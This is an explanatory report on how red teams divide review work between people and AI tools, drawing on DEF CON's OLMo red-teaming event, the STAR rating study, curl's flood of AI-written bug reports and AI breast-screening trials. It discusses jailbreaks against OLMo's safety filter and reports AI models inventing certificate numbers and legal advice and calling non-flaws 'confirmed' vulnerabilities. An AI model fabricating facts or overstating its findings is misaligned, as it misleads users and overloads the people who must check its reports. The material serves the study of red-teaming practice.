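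Repeated runs can show that the assistant keeps producing the number, but not that the number is fake. A person, or a program with access to the records, has to look it up. Agreement among AI models is a poor substitute for that check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a review of the encryption library OpenSSL in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the claim, unanimously agreed that a flaw existed, but a single practical test showed that it did not.

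Next, the reviewer looks for duplicates. Software can group replies by wording, but similarly worded replies can have different causes. For example, the assistant might invent one certificate number because it never searched the database, and give another wrong number because the database contains a typo. If the software merges the two replies, the team may fix one fault and close both cases. Keeping every merged reply attached to the case lets someone separate them later.

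A faulty test set-up can also cause a failure, and repeating the conversation won't reveal this because the same set-up will reproduce the failure. This happened at the second Generative Red Team event, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants submitted 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judges discovered while processing reports that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter too permissively. When the filter detected something harmful, the system asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reports reflected this set-up.

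Software can compare the test settings with those of the public system, but only the settings somebody has told it to compare. At the shop, the red team's copy of the assistant may have no connection to the certificate database. If the invented number disappears once the team connects the database, customers are probably not seeing the failure, though the team has learned what the assistant might do if the database goes down.

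### Deciding whether it breaks a rule

The DEF CON organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, which describes what a model is for and how it should behave. Judges asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the card. The judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

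Reviewers did the quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They returned most reports at the first stage, typically for containing a single example of a known type of failure. Participants had to show that an input was likely to produce bad outputs, not just that it had done so once. The event's software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts, and spot checks found several reports whose data contradicted their arguments. The automated scoring tools "proved more confusing than useful", although today's would probably do better.

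Software is especially unreliable at this step when a rule depends on what the developers intended. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos scanned curl's code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. In those three cases, the model had apparently described the program's behaviour correctly but wrongly judged it a fault.

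### Rating severity and assigning the repair

curl's disclosure policy has four levels of severity, from low to critical, and the team chooses between them by judgment. It rejects the standard numerical scoring system, CVSS, on the grounds that a score often fails to reflect all the factors involved. These include how hard a flaw is to trigger, how common the necessary settings are, and what damage could follow. Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, writes that reporters normally consider their discoveries several degrees worse than the team does, and that the team sometimes imposes its own rating.

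Automated discovery adds to these arguments. In *Category Archives*, Stenberg complains of AI models that find odd combinations of options which do something unexpected but which nobody is likely to use. A program that rates severity by the worst possible outcome would rank many of these near the top. In September 2026, curl's team found that one flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack would need several unlikely conditions at once. At the shop, the reviewer would similarly consider how often parents ask about choking tests and whether they would buy a toy because of the answer.

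The finding then needs an owner who can repair the cause. The owner is probably whoever writes the assistant's instructions if the assistant never searches the database, but it is whoever maintains the records if the database is wrong. Software can propose a repair, though Stenberg finds that AI-written patches are usually incomplete. Outside researchers now run AI models on each of curl's published fixes to look for gaps and similar mistakes. A red team similarly adds new attacks when it retests a repaired assistant.

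### When reviewers disagree

Experiments with radiologists and data labellers suggest that reviewers who see an automated verdict first are more likely to agree with it. Teams can ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the judge's. However, if the queue contains only flagged replies, reviewers already know the judge's verdict. Mixing in some replies that the judge passed would mean reviewers had to decide for themselves. Hiding the judge's reasons can make review harder, because a note such as "certificate not in database" shows a reviewer where to look in a long conversation. The software could show the note after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict, and save both that verdict and any change to it.

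A second reviewer who works independently can catch the first one's mistakes and expose unclear rules. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used two raters for each of 8,360 conversations in which people had tried to make a Google model break a rule. Each rater chose one of four answers, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained the choice in writing. If the two answers were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

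Arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. They often identified the wording that had caused the dispute, such as "promotes" when raters disagreed about whether a fictional story promotes a stereotype by including it. A majority vote of people or automated judges would have settled the case without showing that the rule was unclear. But the arbitrator had read the others' reasoning, so the third rating was not independent. The researchers also had no separate standard for testing the arbitrators' decisions, and their evidence for the method is that the explanations were thoughtful.

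The two-step threshold misses some cases where the raters reach opposite verdicts. If one answers "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't", their answers are only one step apart, so no arbitrator sees the case. A team that needs a yes-or-no decision should send these cases to arbitration too.

Raters in the study agreed moderately, even with written rules. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts. Raters differed on whether to excuse the model when the attacker had tricked or pressured it. A team can remove this sort of disagreement by rewriting the instructions.

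Other disagreements reflect what the raters know. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for other raters, but its tables give 38% or 39%, so the real gap may be about six or seven points. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues also assigned medical questions to medical professionals, and the DEF CON judges consulted legal experts.

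The participants in *STAR* spent 1,622 hours rating conversations, slightly more than the 1,614 hours they spent on the attacks. That comes to about 12 minutes of rating per conversation, and the conversations averaged 16 turns.

Someone also has to make the final decision on each finding. At DEF CON the judges came from OLMo's developer and its safety partner, so the developer helped to judge complaints about its own model. Volunteers helped participants put their case. The curl team also judges reports about its own software, but a reporter can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that settles disputes over the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One did so in February 2026, after the team had refused to class a bug as a vulnerability. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times and upheld its decision in June. The team had fixed the bug in December 2025, so the dispute didn't delay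 the repair.

### Cases that fit no category

Suppose the shop's review form offers four choices: rudeness, privacy, unauthorised discounts and wrong information. The reviewer puts the invented certificate under wrong information, along with 40 replies that gave the wrong delivery time. The team has found a new kind of failure, but the monthly chart only shows 41 cases of wrong information instead of 40, and the team assigns the repair to the person who maintains the delivery schedule. If the reviewer had marked the reply "no violation" because no rule mentions certificates, the records would not show a failure.

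Automated sorting makes it more likely that an output gets a label that doesn't fit, because a classifier with four labels will return one of the four unless it has a way to decline. An "other" label helps only if someone reads the outputs filed under it. The reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 experiment often chose "Other", and a later reader can't learn from the label alone what they had noticed.

The team could instead leave the case open, with a plain description of what seems wrong, a named owner and a review date. It can then search old logs for similar replies, including ones the judge passed. A few matches would justify a new category, and the team could start using the attack generator to look for more.

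One of the DEF CON reports shows why this flexibility is useful. Most participants tried to get past OLMo's safety filter, but a policy researcher noticed that the model card described OLMo as supporting all common uses, which seemed to include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. A judge who asked only whether the model had done something forbidden could have rejected the report. The panel instead changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say that this change makes harm by responsible users much less likely, but they didn't measure its effect, and the model could still answer legal questions.

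In curl's public tracker, every suspected vulnerability starts with a label meaning "assess" and keeps it until the team decides what the problem is. The team can reopen a decision if someone makes a convincing argument, and its list of problems that don't count as vulnerabilities is explicitly incomplete. This process has barely been tested on unfamiliar flaws found by AI. As of May 2026, Stenberg had seen AI tools find many new examples of known kinds of error, but no new kind.

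Open cases also strain the people responsible for them. Stenberg describes the mental toll of a growing list of possible security problems that nobody has checked. A red team can keep a few strange cases open, but if it keeps every doubtful case open, nobody will have time to return to them.

### What AI-written reports did to the curl project

Stenberg's posts describe in unusual detail what happens when AI produces reports faster than people can check them. In May 2025, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg announced that curl would ask every reporter whether they had used AI and would immediately ban anyone who submitted "AI slop". The project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. In July, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of reports were slop and about 5% identified genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took between half an hour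 and three hours from each of three or four people, some of whom had only about three hours a week for curl.

By December 2025, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to publish, as Stenberg (2025) noted in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, although slop was still arriving. The project stopped paying for reports soon afterwards. By April 2026, the slop was no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). About 15–16% of reports now identified genuine vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs.

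Asked what had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of curl's payments may have discouraged some careless reporters, but it can't explain the same trend at more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, whose maintainers reported it in an informal poll.

The reports improved, but the amount of work did not fall. The table applies the low end of Stenberg's 2025 estimate, three people for half an hour each, to both periods.

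| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | about 2 | more than 7 |
| Genuine vulnerabilities | about 5% | 15–16% |
| Checking time per week | 3 hours | more than 10 hours |
| Checking time per genuine vulnerability | 30 hours | about 10 hours |

Checking became three times as productive, but the weekly load still more than tripled. The true figures are probably higher, because the newer reports are long and detailed. Every genuine vulnerability also needs a patch, an investigation of when the fault appeared, and a public explanation. In May 2026, Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on reports and worried about the health of the rest of the team.

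The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to work they had neglected. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share that work. Attackers can also read the reports. Other maintainers have run out of capacity too. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because AI had increased submissions beyond what its reviewers could process.

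Reporters can take over some of the checking. Stenberg asks them for a short explanation in their own words, a program that triggers the flaw, and if possible a patch. Someone who can't explain the problem in a few sentences probably hasn't understood it. A researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new code scanner, reported the serious flaw of September 2026 with a complete environment for reproducing it, and curl's team confirmed it within hours. A red team could require its attack generator to supply the same kind of evidence with every flagged reply, such as a script that repeats the conversation and the database record that contradicts the answer.

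### Fixed rules and expert discretion

Fixed rules treat reporters alike and let a team compare findings from month to month. The DEF CON judges gave up some of this consistency by changing the rewards during the event. On the first day, they added a $50 reward for interesting single examples alongside the $500 reward for showing a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, attacks that get around a model's safeguards, to collect the $50, so at the end of that day the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks. A report that would have earned $50 on Friday could therefore earn nothing on Saturday. But the changes also kept people involved while they learned to collect better evidence. One security engineer, frustrated at first by the rejections and later by the new restriction, went on to win $2,350.

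Reviewers can also change their standard for accepting findings without announcing it. Stenberg now aims to reject more reports of flaws that don't hurt users, partly because the team is overloaded. This may be sensible, since every published vulnerability makes work for security teams around the world. But if a red team did the same, its count of findings would fall when its reviewers were busy, and managers might conclude that the model had become safer.

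Written rules don't guarantee consistency, as the moderate agreement among reviewers in *STAR* shows. They work best for factual questions, such as whether a certificate exists or whether the test settings match the public version. Reviewers need more discretion to judge severity and unfamiliar failures, and they should write down why when they depart from the rules. If the same reason recurs, the team can turn it into a rule and re-judge a sample of old cases to see how much of any change in its totals comes from the new rule.

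## Ways to divide the work within a team

The online shop now has an attack generator, an automated judge and a few people. They could share the work in at least five ways, which differ in what people pass to the software, what the software returns, and when.

| Design | What passes between people and software | What it protects | What it costs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software searches, people review | Flagged replies go to people | The volume of the search | Long queues, and little practice at attacking | Failures that the judge passes |
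| People find, software varies | A human discovery goes to the generator | Practice at noticing something odd | Hours of exploring that may find nothing | Variations stay close to the original idea |
| Both search separately | Nothing, until both have finished | Independent ideas | Duplicated work | Shared instructions leave shared gaps |
| People judge before seeing the AI's verdict | The reviewer's verdict, then the AI's | The reviewer's own judgment | Extra time on every case | Reviewers rush the first verdict or defer afterwards |
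| Software routes cases by risk | A score decides how many people read each reply | Attention for the likeliest failures | Keeping the scores accurate | Failures that look harmless |

A team can mix these designs. The shop might use its generator for most of the searching, have one person explore without it, and ask reviewers for a first verdict only on serious cases.

### What two checks catch together

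When software searches and people review, a failure becomes a finding only if the judge flags it and the reviewer then accepts it. Suppose the judge catches 85% of failures, the reviewer catches 90%, and their errors are independent. Together they catch

0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%

which is fewer than either would catch alone. If the team accepts anything that either of them flags, a failure escapes only when both miss it, so they catch

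1 − (0.15 × 0.10) = 98.5%

The table applies these rules to the shop's 10,000 overnight replies, 100 of which are real failures. The judge wrongly flags 12% of harmless replies, as before, and the reviewer wrongly flags 5%.

| Rule | Failures accepted | False alarms accepted | Precision | Replies the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 85 | 1,188 | 6.7% | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10,000 |
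| Both must flag it | 76.5 | 59 | 56% | 1,273 |
| Either may flag it | 98.5 | 1,624 | 5.7% | 8,727 |

Accepting either verdict raises false alarms because a mistake by one check is now enough to count a harmless reply as a failure. It also adds far more reading, since the reviewer has to read every reply the judge passed. At two minutes a reply, that takes about 291 hours, compared with 42 for the flagged queue. A third person could settle the disagreements, but there would be 1,586 of them, and only 22 would be real failures.

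The 98.5% is probably too high, because people and judges tend to miss some of the same failures. For example, a polite reply with a plausible certificate number can get past both. Suppose six of the reviewer's ten misses are also among the judge's 15. Accepting either verdict then catches 94% of failures. If all ten are among the judge's 15, it catches 90%, the same as the reviewer alone. Requiring both verdicts catches 81% in the first case and 85% in the second, up from 76.5%, because the two checks agree more often. None of these figures includes failures that the generator never provoked.

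Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a similar choice in computer security. Three detectors, any of which could raise an alarm, caught 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless events. When an analyst who was right about 90% of attacks reviewed every alarm, detection fell to 88.5% and false alarms to 0.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing every alarm isn't the best policy for detection. But the simulation counts an attack as dealt with if it raises an alarm that nobody reviews. In a red team, a flag that nobody reads doesn't lead to a repair, so reading fewer flags wouldn't help. The researchers also acknowledge that their detectors are independent, whereas a real attack that evades one may well evade another.

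The shop could use different rules for different failures. If 200 of the replies concern the safety of children's products, one person can read them all in under seven hours, and the team can investigate any reply that either the reviewer or the judge flags. For clumsy jokes about tea towels, the team can investigate only the replies that both flag.

### Starting from a human discovery

Suppose someone testing the assistant by hand notices the invented certificate. The team gives that conversation to the generator, which changes the product, the child's age and the customer's tone, and runs a few thousand versions. The results give the team an estimate of how often the assistant invents certificates. They can also give a clue to the cause, for example if the assistant invents certificates for toys and car seats but never for tea towels.

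In an interview for *Organization Matters*, a study of practice in China by Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), one red-teamer described arriving at this arrangement independently. The red-teamer needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, but good examples were scarce. The red-teamer found that ChatGPT could turn one good example into many without losing quality, and the whole team adopted the method. The red-teamer said the red team then began to lead exercises in place of the defenders (the blue team). Another interviewee, a university researcher, argued that experts have to supply the first examples in any new field because an automated tool has nothing to start from.

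Zhang and colleagues also recommend using software to vary attacks that experts have written. The variations are limited by the expert's original idea, so ten thousand rewordings of the certificate question may never expose a fault in how the assistant handles refunds. They will also produce a long queue of similar replies, which may have to be reviewed by the same person who would otherwise have been exploring refunds.

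### Searching separately

People who see the generator's results first may search where it has already looked or copy its methods. To prevent this, a team can keep the two searches apart until both are finished, then send everything either side reports to adjudication. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a close equivalent, the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. This worked better than the usual two readers alone.

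The meeting matters because it lets the AI call attention to a case without deciding it. The arrangement also depends on the AI flagging few cases. If the shop's generator and judge submitted 1,273 replies to such a meeting, the people in it would have to review the whole queue.

Separate searches can still miss the same faults. If the instructions for both leave out safety claims, both may miss the certificate. People can also be too close to the developers. One interviewee told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults related to that training and become less creative. An outsider who has never seen the model's defences wouldn't have this problem, but might spend a week rediscovering known faults.

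Reports from Reflection and Anthropic show that they already use automated tests alongside bug bounties and other work by people. This is close to the design in which people and software search separately, but separate sections in a report don't guarantee that the searches were independent. Readers also can't learn from a list of methods how many hours people had to explore or who decided what they should look for.

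### Routing by risk in breast screening

The best evidence that a well-chosen division of work can save time without reducing detection comes from a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening. It assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could mark suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists knew the risk score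 from the start but looked at the images once before seeing the marks.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first two rows come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, and the others from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. The last row counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial tested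 whether AI-supported screening would increase these by no more than 20%. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result met that test but didn't show a reduction.

The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. A larger trial began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

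A red team can't simply copy the Swedish design. At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial. The trial saved work by using one reader instead of two in most cases, whereas an automated judge usually replaces the only human reader. If the shop routed its 10,000 replies as the trial did, with one reader for most and two for the riskiest tenth, people would have to do 11,000 readings, taking about 367 hours.

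The target was also familiar. The AI's developers had built and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, which included more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. Red teams have no such examples of a kind of failure that has never been seen before. AI support may help less when people have to work out what they are looking for. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one randomised trial of open-ended medical diagnosis, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap suggests that the doctors had trouble using help that was often right.

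Finally, the researchers could eventually count many of the cancers that screening had missed, because the women fell ill. A parent who believes the invented certificate may never learn it was false, so the shop has no comparable way to find out which low-risk replies it should have read.

Even for cancer, some cases look less risky than they are. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined an AI system's scores for 1,254 breast cancers. The system was much better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening. It gave the highest score to 92.7% of those, but to only 40% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. It gave the lowest score to 26 cancers, most of them interval cancers.

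Among the cancers found at screening, 69 scored below 10, and 21 of those had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read these examinations. If that radiologist had been chosen at random from the two, about ten of the 21 cancers would have been missed, unless the AI's marks had drawn attention to them.

The scores can also drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites, researchers had to reset its threshold because the new images produced a different spread of scores. An update to the shop's assistant could shift its judge's scores in the same way, so a threshold that used to send 300 replies to reviewers might send 3,000, or 30. A drop to 30 would be more dangerous because nobody would complain about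 a shorter queue.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The Swedish radiologists looked at each image before any marks appeared, which is a mild version of asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of making people think first. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

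The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often the 199 participants included in the analysis picked the correct ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a thinking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the thinking steps more than tripled the number of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall, the steps made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who had to think first were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. The people who had to think first seem to have rejected more of the bad advice, but also slightly more of the good advice.

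For a red team, a first verdict is most useful where following the judge's wrong verdict would do serious harm, and less useful for insults that the judge nearly always recognises. The experiment found no significant difference between the three methods, so it gives no reason to prefer a first verdict to a short wait. But even a 30-second wait per reply would add more than ten hours to the shop's queue of 1,273 replies.

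Reviewers may not welcome the extra step. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the arrangements they liked and trusted least, so a team that chose its review software by asking reviewers which version they preferred might well choose the one that lets the most errors through. The benefit was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time without a thinking step and 57% with one. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

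### Evidence in place of a verdict

Another option is for the AI never to give a verdict. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two imaginary friends. One always tells you the right decision and then defends it, while the other asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that AI tools should be more like the second friend, because a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer and an explanation often just makes that answer more persuasive.

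At the shop, a reviewer who suspected a certificate was fake could ask the software for evidence for and against. The software might report that the certificate's number is missing from the database, but also that the laboratory exists and that nobody has updated the database since March. The reviewer would then know what to check.

Experiments on this idea have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that evidence for and against each answer made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did, although slightly more likely to reject correct help. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement when participants judged whether four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each. Some participants could use two buttons to see the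 evidence for and against, and others were given a recommendation, the evidence without buttons, both, or no help. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

The experiments differed in ways that might explain this. Le and colleagues' participants sorted house prices into three bands using six facts, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start. Kornowicz gave people a more complicated task and made them ask for the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study in a clinic, also notes that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

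Miller intended the approach for important, infrequent decisions, so it would be a poor way to clear 1,273 flagged replies. It fits better when a reviewer has one strange reply and half an hour to decide whether it is a new kind of failure. Even then, somebody has to suspect something before they can ask for evidence about it.

### What red-teamers say about their tools and employers

All of these designs assume that people are willing to use the software and free to act on what they find. After two pilot interviews, Ren and colleagues interviewed 15 more people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Of these 15, 11 had high hopes for automated support but avoided relying on the available tools, which they described as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. The tools have improved since the study came out in November 2025, but better accuracy won't necessarily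 make them suit red-teamers' needs. The sample was also small and recruited partly through the participants' own contacts, so it can't show how common these views are.

Some employers had divided the work so narrowly that this was a bigger problem than automation. On one interviewee's team at a social media company, each of the four members monitored a separate list of keywords, and their coordination meetings covered only the keywords. Someone testing a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand forbidden terms and tried to make the chatbot use them. Nobody would be responsible for reporting an invented safety certificate, because it contains no forbidden term.

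Others met resistance when they found something serious. Red-teaming often began after the developers had built the software, when repairs were expensive. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In another, testers got into the system behind a weather-forecasting service and found a flaw that the defenders could not fix. Managers at first liked the testers' fake disaster reports and considered using them to promote the product, but later ordered the attacks to stop. A better attack generator would not have helped in either case.

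Red-teamers often had little standing to object. One project had six junior red-teamers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. At one of them, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about its effects or left.

Zhang and colleagues argue that automation should make red-teamers more proficient as well as faster. For example, software could prepare new recruits with gradually more disturbing material, or show reviewers an artistic rendering of a distressing image. They also want red-teamers to keep the power to shape the work and make real decisions in it. At the shop, this might mean letting a reviewer change the judge's rubric or start a new search without asking a manager.

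When social media companies introduced automated moderation, they expected human moderators to work faster without giving them more support. Zhang and colleagues think this may have contributed to high staff turnover and lawsuits. A red team could repeat the mistake if it used a better attack generator only to give people more attacks to review. Researchers and practitioners are still working out alternatives. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 workshop whose proposed topics included shared libraries of scenarios and ways of calibrating automated results against experts' judgments.

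### Making time to explore

Nobody appears to have tested how often red-teamers should rotate between jobs, so the case for rotation depends on evidence from elsewhere. In simulations, people supervised automation better when they occasionally did the task by hand. Writing attacks may also help preserve skills that reviewing doesn't use. A person might spend one week in four writing attacks without the generator's help, and the other three reviewing flagged replies and checking a sample of those the judge has passed.

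Rotation has drawbacks. People lose time at each handover, and a specialist in medical questions may be wasted on refunds. Rotation also spreads disturbing material among more people. That may be fairer than leaving it all to the people who object least, but people still need to be able to refuse it.

Protected exploration time means hours in which people can test anything they like and nobody expects a finding. It is easier to estimate what the team loses than what it gains. If a reviewer at the shop explores for one eight-hour day a week, 240 flagged replies go unread. At the queue's precision of 6.7%, about 16 of them are real failures. If 80 of the 85 failures in the queue are insults, as in the earlier example, about 15 of those 16 are insults too. The team misses 15 more examples of a fault it already knows about, and perhaps one of something else, but gains a day in which someone might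 notice the certificate. That seems worthwhile, though it would be less so if every reply in the queue contained a different serious failure.

Exploration is easy to cancel when the queue is long, because a team can count the items in the queue but not the failures it hasn't discovered. Scheduling a fixed day for exploration offers some protection, as does keeping a short record of what the person tried, which shows that they were working even if they found nothing.

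Outsourcing can make exploration almost impossible. Contractors usually follow structured guidelines and earn an hourly rate or a fee per task, according to Zhang and colleagues. A contractor at the shop who is paid per reply and spends ten minutes looking up a strange certificate loses the pay for five ordinary replies. An hourly rate removes this penalty unless the client also sets a quota. The client could pay separately for reports of anything the guidelines don't cover, and name an employee who has to answer them.

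Counting findings creates similar problems inside a company. A reviewer with a monthly target will do better by accepting 40 variations of one insult than by spending a day on the certificate. Counting causes instead of replies would reduce the 40 to one, but it would still reward people for picking easy faults. Asking only for novelty doesn't work either. In Ren and colleagues' study, one manager told a red team to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. The team therefore had no reason to check whether they had.

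A red team can also face pressure to report few problems, like the testers whose managers wanted the defenders to win. A low count may then mean that the model is safe, that the team had no time to explore, or that people have learned not to report certain things. Managers can tell these apart more easily if the red team answers to someone who isn't responsible for the release date, and if its reports include the hours spent exploring and the findings that the developers declined to fix.

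## Testing whether a team can still detect unfamiliar failures

Time to explore helps only if the explorer notices something strange, and experts often don't. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had pasted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the 24 didn't see it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

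Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. It differs from missing a rare target that one is looking for, as when a radiologist searching for nodules misses one.

Expertise can make people more likely to miss something unfamiliar. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices whether pairs of prints matched, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. When the gorilla was small and near the edge, six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it. When it covered most of the print, disguised as thicker ridges, two of 20 analysts and nine of 20 novices noticed it. Yet the analysts spent about twice as long as the novices on the last pair, and across the whole experiment they judged 93% of pairs correctly, while the novices judged 69% correctly.

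Robson and Tangen suggest that analysts have learned to ignore differences in pressure, which are little help in identifying whose print it is. The analysts were also twice as old on average, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant when they counted only people who noticed the gorilla before any follow-up questions. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers on the problem in radiology, although some of them used objects that mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass.

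An experienced reviewer of the online shop's assistant may likewise have learned to skip reference numbers, because they never affect whether a reply is rude. That reviewer would also skip an invented certificate number. Good results on familiar failures therefore don't show that a team would notice an unfamiliar one, and the team needs other ways to find out.

### Seeded failures

A seeded failure is a known failure that someone secretly places in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Officers who spot the weapon learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that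 many countries require the system, but that some of its images look unrealistic. Officers could therefore learn to recognize signs of editing instead of weapons.

A red team can test reviewers with failures that earlier reviewers have confirmed, preferably from the current version of the assistant so that reviewers can't spot them by their style. If the shop hides 20 of these in its queue and a reviewer flags 18, the hit rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. Flagging 90 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 82% and 95%.

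Seeds also change the conditions they are supposed to test. A random sample of 300 replies that the shop's judge passed would contain an average of about 0.5 real failures. Adding 20 seeds would make failures nearly 40 times as common. People are better at finding common targets than rare ones, so the reviewer would probably do better on the seeds than on real failures in an ordinary week.

The same effect can make seeding useful as training. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was to insert short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that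 the bursts lead people to expect more targets, so they report one more readily when they return to ordinary searching.

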